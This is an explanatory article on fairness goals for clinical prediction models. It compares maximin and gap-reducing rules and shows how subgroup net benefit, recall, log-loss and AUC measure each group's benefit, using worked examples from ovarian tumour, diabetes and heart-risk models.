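# Maximin and gap-reducing fairness goals for subgroup benefit in clinical prediction models

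## Clinical prediction models, protected groups and measures of fairness

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a condition. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has the condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that the patient will develop it within a set period. Developers build these models with statistical regression or, increasingly, with machine learning. Researchers have published a great many, but few have changed medical practice much. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) names two exceptions: QRISK3, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX, which estimates fracture risk.

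The predicted probability helps decide who gets a drug, a scan or an operation. If a model works well for one ethnic group and badly for another, the second group benefits less from it, and often its health was already worse. One response is to make the group that fares worst as well off as possible. Another, which is often a different aim, is to reduce the difference between groups.

### From a patient to a decision

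Take a woman with an ovarian tumour who is about to have surgery. Her doctor needs to know whether to plan an advanced cancer operation or a conservative one, and can use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that such a tumour is malignant. The doctor enters her predictors (the facts the model takes as input), among them her age and the size of the tumour. In an ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the model multiplies each predictor x by a weight b, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

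risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Suppose her risk comes out at 30%. That number decides nothing until somebody sets a treatment threshold, written t*, above which treating is worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of the advanced operation to a woman whose tumour is malignant, and H the harm of it to a woman whose tumour is benign. At risk p the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. The two are equal at the threshold, so

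t* / (1 − t*) = H / B

A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which makes H/B one ninth. This means surgeons accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. Our patient gets the advanced operation because her risk is 30%, while a woman with a 4% risk would not.

The threshold is a judgement about harms, and doctors disagree about it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report that the thresholds clinicians from different countries consider reasonable for ADNEX range from 5% to 40%. Clinicians who choose 5% accept up to 19 needless operations for each needed one, while those who choose 40% accept up to 1.5. Thresholds also differ between decisions. Patient.info, a health information site, says doctors should offer statins at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% if lifestyle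 changes have not worked. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, use a five-year diabetes risk of 15% for referral to a lifestyle programme and a six-year lung cancer risk of 1.5% for a CT scan.

### Hits, misses and two kinds of accuracy

Van Calster and colleagues checked ADNEX on 894 women whose diagnosis surgery later settled. At the 10% threshold the results were these:

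| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Recall (also called sensitivity or the true positive rate) is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Recall and the false positive rate change when the threshold moves, but prevalence does not. Lowering the threshold raises recall and also the number of needless operations.

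Two further properties describe the risk estimates themselves and don't depend on a threshold. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUC of 0.5. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, which means that if you pick one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour at random, the woman with the malignant tumour has the higher estimated risk 91% of the time.

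Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration than on ranking. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates added up to, so the estimates were too low on average. A model can rank patients well even when its estimates are far too low. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold.

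Calibration matters a good deal for fairness between groups. If a group of patients has a true risk of 12% but a predicted risk of 8%, a treatment threshold of 10% leaves them all untreated, however well the model ranks them among themselves.

### Protected attributes and uneven performance

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex or deprivation, that defines the groups being compared for fairness. Some protected attributes are set by anti-discrimination law, and others can come from an institution's own values, according to *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, a study of models that detect a form of heart disease. Both the list and the available data vary by country. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) explains that American hospitals routinely record race and ethnicity,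 while Danish law forbids or tightly restricts doing so. Comparisons across these groups that are routine in the United States may therefore be impossible in Denmark.

Without such a comparison, a good average can hide poor performance in one group. For example, a model with 97% recall in a large group and 77% in a small one has 95% recall overall if the small group accounts for a tenth of the cases.

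One reason for such differences is that the smaller group supplied few training cases. Developers usually use pooled training, which fits one model to all patients by minimising the average error. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues drew their diabetes data from UK Biobank, a large British research database. Of 477,558 people, 94.3% were white, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black. Missing a pattern that holds only among the Black participants barely raises the average error, so the model is unlikely to capture it. The small numbers also make such failures harder to detect afterwards.

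Having few cases from a group probably doesn't fully explain a model's errors, though. Chakradeo and colleagues describe the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a diabetes model whose development data over-represented white participants. It underestimated risk in Black Americans, as one might expect, but it also overestimated risk in white Americans, the group it had the most data on.

Prevalence can also differ between groups. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, hospitals admitted 56.20% of emergency patients aged 65 or over and 31.45% of younger ones. The model ranked patients almost equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.8092 and 0.8145, but a single threshold will normally flag a larger share of the older patients. It should do so if the estimates are well calibrated, so unequal flagging alone is not evidence of a fault.

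A model's inputs can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through a fingertip. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which delayed their treatment. Reported symptoms can be inaccurate too. A pediatrician who worked with Chakradeo and colleagues described a symptom score for inflammatory bowel disease on which families with low health literacy tend to under-report symptoms. Their children get lower scores and may wait longer for treatment.

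A biased label is the hardest problem to spot. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and it may be a poor proxy for what matters. For example, an American algorithm used health-care costs to measure health need and rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Similarly, if doctors under-diagnose a disease in one group, the model underestimates that group's risk. Recall and calibration do not reveal this bias because analysts compute both against the same faulty records.

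### Four standard criteria

Researchers in machine learning have turned the idea of a fair model into equations. Write A for a patient's group, R for the predicted risk, Ŷ = 1 if the model flags the patient, and Y = 1 if the patient has or will develop the condition. P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing among people for whom the second holds. For any two groups a and b:

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
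- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Calibration within groups requires a predicted risk to mean what it says in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every risk r and every group a.

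Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with lending in mind. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The medical equivalent is that people who are or will become ill should have the same chance of being flagged for care, whatever their group.

An invented example shows how the criteria differ. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second will develop a disease. In both groups, a model flags 80% of those who will develop it and 10% of those who will not, so equal opportunity and equalised odds hold. The model flags 160 + 80 = 240 people in the first group and 80 + 90 = 170 in the second. These selection rates of 24% and 17% differ, so demographic parity fails. It would fail even for a perfect model,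 which would flag 20% and 10%, and Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in the criterion. The risk among flagged people also differs, as 67% of them in the first group will develop the disease but only 47% in the second. If the model produced only the flag, no single risk estimate for flagged people would be correct in both groups, so calibration within groups would fail too.

Medicine has not settled on one measure of fairness. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* tested calibration, AUC and several error rates. The study notes that medical researchers often prize calibration within groups because it covers the whole range of risk, while error rates describe a single threshold (5% in that study). Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics across 42 publications. Only 19 were designed for health care, and just one, subgroup net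 benefit, measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on a model do patients more good than harm.

### Levels and gaps

Most of the 63 metrics judge a group's figure only by comparing it with another group's. To see what this can leave out, suppose a hospital has two models to choose from. Suppose also that we can score the benefit each group gets from a model on a common scale, such as serious illnesses prevented per 1,000 people minus the harm of needless treatment.

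| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Benefit of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Second model | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gap is the difference in benefit between the best-off and worst-off groups. A hospital that wants the smallest gap picks the second model, which has no gap, even though Group 1 loses one unit of benefit and Group 2 loses five.

Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off group has the highest benefit. It picks the first model here because that model's worst-off group has a benefit of 5, compared with 4 for the second. The 9 does not affect the choice.

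Levelling up narrows the gap by raising the lower group's benefit, for instance by improving the first model until Group 1 gets 7 while Group 2 stays at 9. Levelling down narrows it by reducing the higher group's benefit without helping the lower group. Replacing the first model with the second is a drastic case of levelling down, because the lower group loses as well.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how developers might narrow a gap between groups first by helping the worse-off group and then by harming the better-off one. They imagine a lung cancer risk model with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developers take the Black patients whom the model rated low risk with the least confidence and relabel them as high risk. This catches more cancers but leads to more needless scans, and the developers eventually decide that further relabelling would reduce accuracy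 too much. They can still close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk, but this finds no more cancers in Black patients and misses some in white patients. A recall gap of ten percentage points shrinks to five whether recall rises by five points in one group or falls by five in the other, so readers cannot tell which happened from the size of the gap alone.

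## Measuring how much each group benefits

The hospital in the last example could compare its two models because it had a score for each group's benefit. Such a score has to combine hits, misses and needless treatment in one number that means the same thing in every group. Net benefit, the usual measure in medicine, combines them well but is poorly suited to comparing groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues adapted it into subgroup net benefit to make those comparisons possible.

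### From four outcomes to net benefit

A decision based on a model can end in four ways, and each has a value, or utility, for the patient. Let a be the utility of a true positive (ill and treated), b of a false positive (healthy and treated), c of a false negative (ill and untreated) and d of a true negative (healthy and untreated). "Ill" here includes people who will become ill. If TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of each among N people, the average utility is

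U = (a·TP + b·FP + c·FN + d·TN) / N

The benefit of treating an ill person, called B in the ADNEX example, is a − c, and the harm of treating a healthy one, H, is d − b. The threshold formula becomes

t* / (1 − t*) = (d − b) / (a − c)

The false negatives are the ill people whom the model did not flag, so FN = πN − TP, where π is the prevalence. Likewise TN = (1 − π)N − FP. Putting both into the formula for U gives

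U = (a − c) × [TP − FP·t*/(1 − t*)] / N + d − (d − c)π

Only the first term depends on the model. Analysts drop the rest, take a − c as their unit and get net benefit:

NB = [TP − FP·t*/(1 − t*)] / N

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven ill people in every 100 and treating nobody needlessly. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, the net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. It is 0.428 if all 894 women get the advanced operation and 0 if none do. Using the model instead of operating on everyone therefore gains the equivalent of about 1.4 extra true positives per 100 women. Where doctors disagree about the threshold, analysts plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds.

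A model's net benefit is positive whenever the share of flagged people who are ill exceeds the threshold. For ADNEX, that share was 72%, far above the 10% threshold.

The same lead is nine times as large, at 13 per 100 women, when counted in needless operations avoided. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the choice of unit changes the size of the difference between models but never which model wins. The change in size is harmless when someone is choosing a model for one population. It matters more for a goal that concerns the size of a gap between groups, especially if the groups have different thresholds and so different conversion rates.

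### Why net benefit misleads between groups

Analysts drop the terms d − (d − c)π. This can't change the ranking of models, because the terms are the same for every model, but they differ between groups because prevalence differs.

A policy of treating no one produces no true positives and no false positives, so its net benefit is 0 in every group. But if 6% of one group and 2% of another will develop diabetes, the policy leaves the first group with three times the rate of untreated disease.

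The maximum net benefit also differs between groups. A perfect model flags all the ill people and nobody else, so its net benefit equals the prevalence. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) includes this limit in its definition of net benefit. A perfect model would score 0.06 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. Some researchers therefore divide net benefit by prevalence to get standardised net benefit, on which a perfect model scores 1 in every group. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study of models that predict prolonged opioid use, reports standardised net benefit for patient groups with a high prevalence. Treating no one still scores 0 in both groups after standardising.

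### Putting prevalence back

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues keep the prevalence term and change the unit. Their unit is d − c, the difference between being healthy and being ill without treatment. Setting d = 1 and c = 0 gives

sNB = 1 − π + λ·NB, where λ = (a − c)/(d − c)

The first part, 1 − π, is the share of the group without the outcome. It equals the group's sNB if nobody is treated, so an untreated group has an sNB of 1 if everyone is healthy and 0 if everyone is ill. The second part is what model-guided treatment adds.

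λ is the fraction of the loss from illness that treatment recovers. It is 1 if treatment cures everyone who needs it and 0 if treatment is useless. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose using the relative risk reduction, the proportion by which treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome. A trial of one lifestyle programme found that it cut new cases of diabetes by 58%, so they set λ to 0.58 for diabetes. For lung cancer screening they use 0.20, an estimate of the reduction in deaths from the disease.

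Each group can have its own λ. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a meta-analysis of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which a standard fall in cholesterol cut major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women. The paper applies these figures to SCORE2, a European heart-risk model, at a threshold of 3%. The model's net benefit in women is 0.03235, which with λ = 0.15 is a gain of 49 units per 10,000 women. Using the men's λ of 0.28 would make the gain appear to be 91 units.

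A group with its own λ will usually need its own t*. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% and has a 1% risk of an equally serious side effect. The benefit equals the harm at a heart-attack risk of 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, this threshold would fall to 5%. By the same reasoning, if a 3% threshold is right for men on cholesterol-lowering drugs and the side effects are equally common in women, the threshold for women should be about 5.6%. Analysts who change λ for one group but not t* assume, perhaps without noticing, that the harm of treatment differs in the same proportion.

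A population's sNB is the mean of its groups' sNBs, weighted by group size. This holds even if λ and t* differ between groups. So raising one group's sNB without changing the others' always raises the population's.

### A worked example

Suppose a diabetes model flags people for a lifestyle programme at t* = 15%, with λ = 0.58. There are two groups of 10,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
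| Will develop diabetes without treatment | 600 (π = 6%) | 200 (π = 2%) |
| True positives | 300 | 60 |
| False positives | 900 | 200 |
| Net benefit | 0.0141 | 0.0025 |
| sNB if nobody is treated | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| sNB with the model | 0.948 | 0.981 |

At a 15% threshold, each false positive cancels 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 of a true positive. In group 1, 900 false positives cancel 159 of the 300 true positives, leaving 141 per 10,000, or 0.0141. Multiplying by 0.58 gives 0.008, and adding 0.940 gives 0.948. The same calculation raises group 2's value from 0.980 to 0.981.

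Group 2 does badly by net benefit, but group 1 is clearly the worse off by sNB, even though it gains nearly six times as much from the model (82 units per 10,000 people against 14). The gap between the groups narrows from 400 to 332 units per 10,000 without either group losing benefit.

The population's sNB is 0.965 if the groups are equally large, and 0.978 if group 1 is only a tenth of the population.

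The chosen values also imply a loss of 0.58 × 0.176 = 0.10 units for each needless referral, a tenth of the loss from untreated diabetes. That seems high for advice on diet and exercise. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues took the 15% threshold from clinical practice, where it may partly reflect the programme's cost and capacity. If so, the calculation subtracts a cost to the health service from each group's benefit. With no penalty for needless referrals, group 1 would gain 174 units per 10,000 instead of 82.

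### Levels and gains

Equity can be judged in levels, by comparing the groups' sNBs, or in gains, by comparing only what the model adds, λ·NB. In the worked example, applying a maximin rule to levels means improving the result for group 1, for instance by finding some of the 300 cases that the model missed there. If the rule is applied to gains instead, the priority is group 2, even though it is already the healthier group.

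The main reason to care about the level is that patients live with it. People concerned about diabetes in a disadvantaged ethnic group care how much diabetes the group ends up with, regardless of how much one model contributed. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues take this view and recommend comparing levels before and after a model comes into use. In their UK Biobank data, the ethnic group with the lowest level also gained most from the diabetes model, so comparing levels and comparing gains again gave opposite results.

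The case for measuring gains is that developers control the gain but not prevalence. Group 1 had 0.940 of its 0.948 before anyone built a model. Even a perfect model would raise it to 0.975, which is below the 0.980 that group 2 has with nobody treated. Group 1 therefore remains the worst-off group under any model that doesn't seriously harm group 2. Maximin is simple to apply here because it reduces to maximising group 1's benefit. A target of zero gap would be perverse, since the gap can't be closed without harming group 2.

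Equal gains are an odd target too, since a group with little disease has little to gain. A model can add at most λπ, which is 348 units per 10,000 in group 1 and 116 in group 2, so even perfect models would produce unequal gains. An analyst can instead compare the shares of the attainable gain, which are 24% for group 1 and 12% for group 2. Group 2's low share is a reason to check whether the model works poorly there, but it isn't proof, because in a low-risk group fewer of the people who fall ill have a risk above 15%.

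It seems sensible to use levels to decide whom to help and gains to find out where the model falls short.

Gains are also measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which group appears to gain more. In the SCORE2 data, men gain more than women when the model is compared with treating no one (a net benefit of 0.05885 versus 0.03235). Compared with treating everyone, women gain 0.00345 and men lose 0.00160. A claim that "both groups benefit" should therefore state the baseline. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to produce this conflict and suspect that poor calibration in men explains the loss, so these figures should not be used to judge SCORE2 itself.

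A model can even beat both default policies overall and lose to one of them in each group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs such a case with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The following invented numbers have the same effect:

| | Flagged | Of whom ill | Not flagged | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men | 10 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 50 women | 40 | 36 | 10 | 6 |

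At a 50% threshold, one false positive cancels one true positive. The model has 40 true positives and 10 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.30, compared with 0 for treating everyone or no one. But six of the ten men it flags are healthy, so men would do better if doctors treated none of them. Six of the ten women it does not flag are ill, so women would do better if doctors treated all women. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, since 80% of the people it flags are ill and 20% of the others are.

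### What the measure assumes

An sNB of 1 means that a group is free of the outcome the model predicts, but not necessarily of other illnesses. A group can be the worst off for diabetes and the best off for lung cancer, so a hospital that applies maximin to each model separately may help different groups each time. A single model's sNB can't show whether this makes the health service fairer overall.

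Setting health at 1 and untreated illness at 0 in every group assumes that falling ill is equally bad for everyone. Wang and colleagues examine what happens when it isn't. They compare adding up results from different groups to adding up money from different months. A trader who loses $240,000 in March and makes $250,000 in June is ahead in dollars but behind in gold if the price of gold rose from $92 to $108 a gram in between.

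The medical example has two equally large groups and a 6.25% threshold. Treating an ill person adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and 45 in the second. Compared with treating everyone, using a model lowers net benefit by 0.0173 in the first group and raises it by 0.0227 in the second, so the model has the higher average net benefit. In quality of life, however, the first group loses 1.04 points per person and the second gains 1.02, so treating everyone is very slightly better.

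Subgroup net benefit works in this case as long as each group has its own λ, because the difference between health and untreated illness is 66 points in both groups. It fails if that difference varies between groups, as it might if untreated diabetes does more damage in a group with poor access to care. In the worked example, group 1 falls short of full health by 0.052 and group 2 by 0.019. Diabetes would have to be about 2.8 times as bad for people in group 2 before the two groups were equally badly off, so the ranking looks fairly safe. It might not be if the levels were closer, so this check is useful for any comparison of levels.

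Using the relative risk reduction as a proxy for λ assumes that one measured outcome can stand for everything that treatment does for an ill person. For lung cancer screening, that outcome is death from lung cancer, so the formula's unit of benefit is the chance that an unscreened patient with lung cancer dies of it. If that chance is 90% in one group and 70% in another, the two groups' benefits are again measured in different units.

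Measures of benefit also differ in whom they count as harmed by treatment. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues subtract harm only for false positives. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies statins and assumes the same harm for everyone who takes them, including the people they help. Its formula equals the usual net benefit multiplied by the relative risk reduction and by 1 − t*. In the diabetes example, the factor 1 − t* lowers λ from 0.58 to 0.49, which barely changes either group's sNB. At a threshold of 40%, it would remove two fifths of the gain.

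Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say that choosing reasonable values for the threshold and the benefit is relatively simple, and that analysts can explore a range. This is probably true for a whole population but less convincing for single groups, where there is little evidence on treatment effects. In the SCORE2 example, using the model is better than treating everyone if the drugs cut women's risk by 15% but worse if they cut it by 12%, and few trials are precise enough to distinguish these effects.

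**Full uptake.** The formula assumes that everyone the model flags is treated. Unlike trial participants, who have agreed to take part, flagged people may decline, miss the letter or be unable to take time off work. If a fraction u of those flagged in a group accept treatment, and they are typical of those flagged, the group's gain is u·λ·NB. With 40% uptake in group 1 and 80% in group 2, the gains in the worked example fall from 82 and 14 units per 10,000 to 33 and 11. Improving the invitations might then help group 1 more than improving the model.

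Prevalence should be the share of people who would fall ill without treatment, but Wang and colleagues note that the developers of SCORE2 did not account for preventive treatment that began during follow-up. Measured prevalence will be too low in groups that doctors already treat well and in groups whose disease is under-recorded.

### Recall, log-loss and AUC as measures of benefit

Many fairness studies avoid choosing λ and t* by using a standard performance measure as a stand-in for benefit. The choice of measure affects which group counts as worst off.

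Recall in the worked example is 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, so a rule that maximises the lowest recall would help group 2. Recall does not account for false positives, so a model that flags everybody has perfect recall in every group. Recall also does not reflect how common the disease is, even though a ten-point rise finds 60 more cases in group 1 and 20 more in group 2.

Developers usually fit a model by minimising log-loss. For a predicted risk p, log-loss is −ln(p) if the person falls ill and −ln(1 − p) if not, averaged over everyone. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, observe that clinical decisions may depend on specific thresholds, which log-loss does not account for. For example, if a person will develop diabetes, raising their predicted risk from 60% to 80% cuts their log-loss by 0.29 but does not change their treatment.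 Raising it from 14% to 16% cuts their log-loss by only 0.13, but takes them over the threshold for the programme.

Prevalence also distorts comparisons of log-loss between groups. A model that gave everyone in a group the group's average risk would have a log-loss of 0.23 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2, though equally uninformative in both. Group 1 would appear worst off, as it does when groups are ranked by sNB, but the two rankings differ for common conditions. With the same kind of model, a group with 90% prevalence has a log-loss of 0.33 and a group with 50% prevalence has 0.69, so the group with higher prevalence looks better served.

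AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but doesn't account for the threshold or calibration. *Decision curve analysis* describes two prostate cancer models, and the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) is somewhat miscalibrated. Comparing their AUCs therefore doesn't show which would benefit patients more. Pfohl and colleagues trained heart-risk models to improve the lowest AUC or the worst log-loss of any group. These models typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinarily trained models did, provided that doctors chose thresholds to suit the treatment and the model's calibration.

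AUC also doesn't show when a model sets one whole group's risks too low. Analysts normally calculate it within each group, so it only reflects how the model ranks Black patients against other Black patients, for example. Earlier researchers dealt with this by calculating an AUC for every pairing of groups, which takes 16 numbers for four groups.

In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (August 2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed one number per group, the group-level AUC (gAUC). It applies the usual AUC calculation to pairs of one person who fell ill and one who did not, using every pair that includes at least one member of the group. Another measure, gCI, does the same for the time until an event. They tried both on PREVENT, a set of American equations for ten-year heart risk, using the health records of 166,088 people.

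The gAUC and gCI results differed a good deal from the usual within-group ones. Within-group AUCs were similar for Black, white and Asian patients, at 0.772, 0.773 and 0.785. Their gAUCs were 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710, which makes Asian patients the worst served on that measure. But Asian patients had the highest gCI, at 0.840, against 0.765 for Black and 0.767 for white patients. Hispanic patients also scored below other patients on gAUC and above them on gCI. The pattern was reversed for publicly insured patients, whose gAUC was higher than their within-group AUC (0.825 against 0.676) and whose gCI was lower than their within-group time-based measure (0.630 against 0.683).

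Anyone using these measures to find the worst-off group would thus get opposite answers from the same equations and patients. Part of the problem may be that the measures mix two kinds of pair. If a model sets a small group's risks too low, the group's ill members might rank above healthy outsiders only 60% of the time, while its healthy members rank below ill outsiders 95% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the average is about 78%, which looks acceptable even though the group's ill members still miss out on treatment. The balance between the two kinds of pair probably also differs between gAUC and gCI, because people with short follow-up enter fewer of the time-based comparisons. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimates are very uncertain for small groups and do not capture calibration, and they advise against using the measures alone.

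## Stating the equity goal and seeing when maximin and gap reduction conflict

Once every group has a benefit score, a hospital still needs a rule for choosing between options that help different groups. An option can be a model, a threshold or a way of sharing out treatment places. Write b₁, b₂, … for the groups' benefits under an option, in sNB or any other unit that means the same thing in every group, and w₁, w₂, … for the groups' shares of the population. Most goals then come down to one of these rules:

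- Highest mean: choose the option with the largest w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …
- Maximin: choose the option with the largest min(b₁, b₂, …).
- Leximin: apply maximin, break ties by the benefit of the second worst-off group, then by that of the third, and so on.
- Smallest gap: choose the option with the smallest max(b₁, b₂, …) − min(b₁, b₂, …).
- Smallest gap with no group made worse off: do the same, but only among options that leave every group at least as well off as a stated baseline, such as current care.

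The highest mean ignores equity and serves as a point of comparison. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues state the equity goal both as maximin and, more generally, as narrowing gaps by levelling up the groups with low sNB. These two versions of the goal can rank the same two options in opposite orders.

### Two groups

Suppose a change of policy gives the worse-off group x and the better-off group y, with losses as negative numbers, and the worse-off group stays the worse-off one. The lowest benefit rises by x and the gap changes by y − x. The change is therefore an improvement under maximin if x is positive, and under the smallest-gap rule if x is greater than y. These are the possible cases, with an example of each:

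| What happens | x | y | Maximin | Leximin | Smallest gap | Smallest gap, no group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, the worse-off more | 3 | 1 | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Both gain, the better-off more | 1 | 3 | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Both gain equally | 2 | 2 | Better | Better | Same | Same |
| The worse-off gain, the better-off lose | 2 | −1 | Better | Better | Better | Excluded |
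| Only the better-off gain | 0 | 2 | Same | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Only the better-off lose | 0 | −2 | Same | Worse | Better | Excluded |
| Both lose, the better-off more | −1 | −3 | Worse | Worse | Better | Excluded |
| The worse-off lose, the better-off gain | −1 | 2 | Worse | Worse | Worse | Excluded |

Maximin and minimizing the gap agree whenever the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group. They conflict when both groups gain but the better-off group gains more, and when both groups lose but the better-off group loses more.

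Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues produced a case where both groups lose using their diabetes data. As a benchmark, they simulated a policy that referred a random 5% of people. It narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups by 25 units per 10,000 by harming both groups through false positives. The white group lost more because fewer of its members would have developed diabetes, so more of its referrals were needless.

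When x is 0, maximin ranks the options equally. A hospital that used only maximin could therefore improve care for the better-off group or make it much worse without breaking its rule. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next-lowest benefit when the lowest is tied.

Levelling up means narrowing the gap without making any group worse off, which requires x > y and y ≥ 0. Since x must then be positive, any levelling up between two groups in a fixed order is also an improvement under maximin. The reverse isn't true, because maximin also allows changes that help both groups but the better-off group more, or that help the worse-off group at the better-off group's expense.

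All this assumes that the groups stay in the same order. If benefits of 50 and 60 become 75 and 62, the worse-off group has gained far more than the other, but the gap has grown from 10 to 13. Under maximin, this is an improvement because the lowest benefit has risen from 50 to 62.

### More groups, and ratios

With three or more groups, the lowest benefit and the gap may not reflect changes in the middle groups. Suppose three groups have benefits of 50, 60 and 80, and the middle one falls to 52. The lowest benefit and the gap stay the same, so this is a loss only under leximin and the highest-mean goal. Helping the group that was worst off is also no longer enough to satisfy maximin. If benefits of 50, 55 and 80 become 60, 48 and 80, the first group gains 10 but the lowest benefit falls from 50 to 48. Analysts should therefore identify the worst-off group separately under each option.

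Several measures take the middle groups into account. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues report the average gap between the white group and the other three, as well as the largest gap. NICE advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Its *Support document* accepts simple gaps and ratios between the top and bottom groups, as well as regressions that use the groups in between.

A more elaborate index comes from Strayhorn, Vanness and Collins (2024), in *Optimizing Interventions for Equitability*. They rank five groups from least to most advantaged and measure how far an intervention's gains are concentrated at either end. This works for deprivation but not for ethnicity, which has no natural order. It also shares a weakness with the gap. In their simulated trial of support for people taking HIV medicines, skills sessions alone give the least advantaged person an expected gain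 of 1 and the most advantaged person 0. A package of all four components gives them 2.5 and 2. The sessions alone score much better on the index, although the package does more for everyone. (It also costs $675 against $250, which Strayhorn and colleagues weigh separately.)

Whether the gap narrows can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If groups with benefits of 50 and 80 gain 5 and 7, the difference grows from 30 to 32 but the ratio falls from 1.60 to 1.58. The ratio falls whenever the worse-off group gains proportionally more, which is easier to achieve than a larger absolute gain. Maximin gives the same answer either way because it depends only on the lowest benefit.

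### What exactly equal errors cost

Many machine learning methods try to equalise error rates between groups. Minimax error, which is maximin applied to errors, instead minimises the largest group error. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) points out that a minimax-error model gives no group a higher error than a model with exactly equal errors would, as long as both come from the same set of models.

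The proof is short. Let M be the minimax model, and let E be a model from the same set under which every group has the same error e. For any group i:

error of i under M ≤ largest group error under M ≤ largest group error under E = e

The first step holds because no group's error exceeds the largest one. The second holds because M's largest group error is the smallest of any model in the set, and E is in the set. The last holds because every group's error under E is e. Group i therefore does at least as well under M as under E. The same argument works for sNB with the inequalities reversed, so a maximin model gives every group at least as much sNB as any model that gives all groups the same sNB.

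If M's errors are unequal, at least one group does strictly better under M than under E. Diana and colleagues describe building the best equal-error model by finding the minimax model and then adding errors for every group that does better than the worst-off one until all the errors match, which is wasteful because the added errors don't help the worst-off group.

The result requires both models to come from the same set, because if E can use ethnicity as a predictor and M can't, E may be better for everybody. It also applies to errors in the data at hand. For new patients, the size of the smallest group limits how certain we can be about the largest group error. Minimax on false negatives alone is useless, because a model can achieve it by flagging everyone. Diana and colleagues instead minimise the overall error while capping each group's error rate, which for false negatives amounts to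 a minimum rate constraint on recall.

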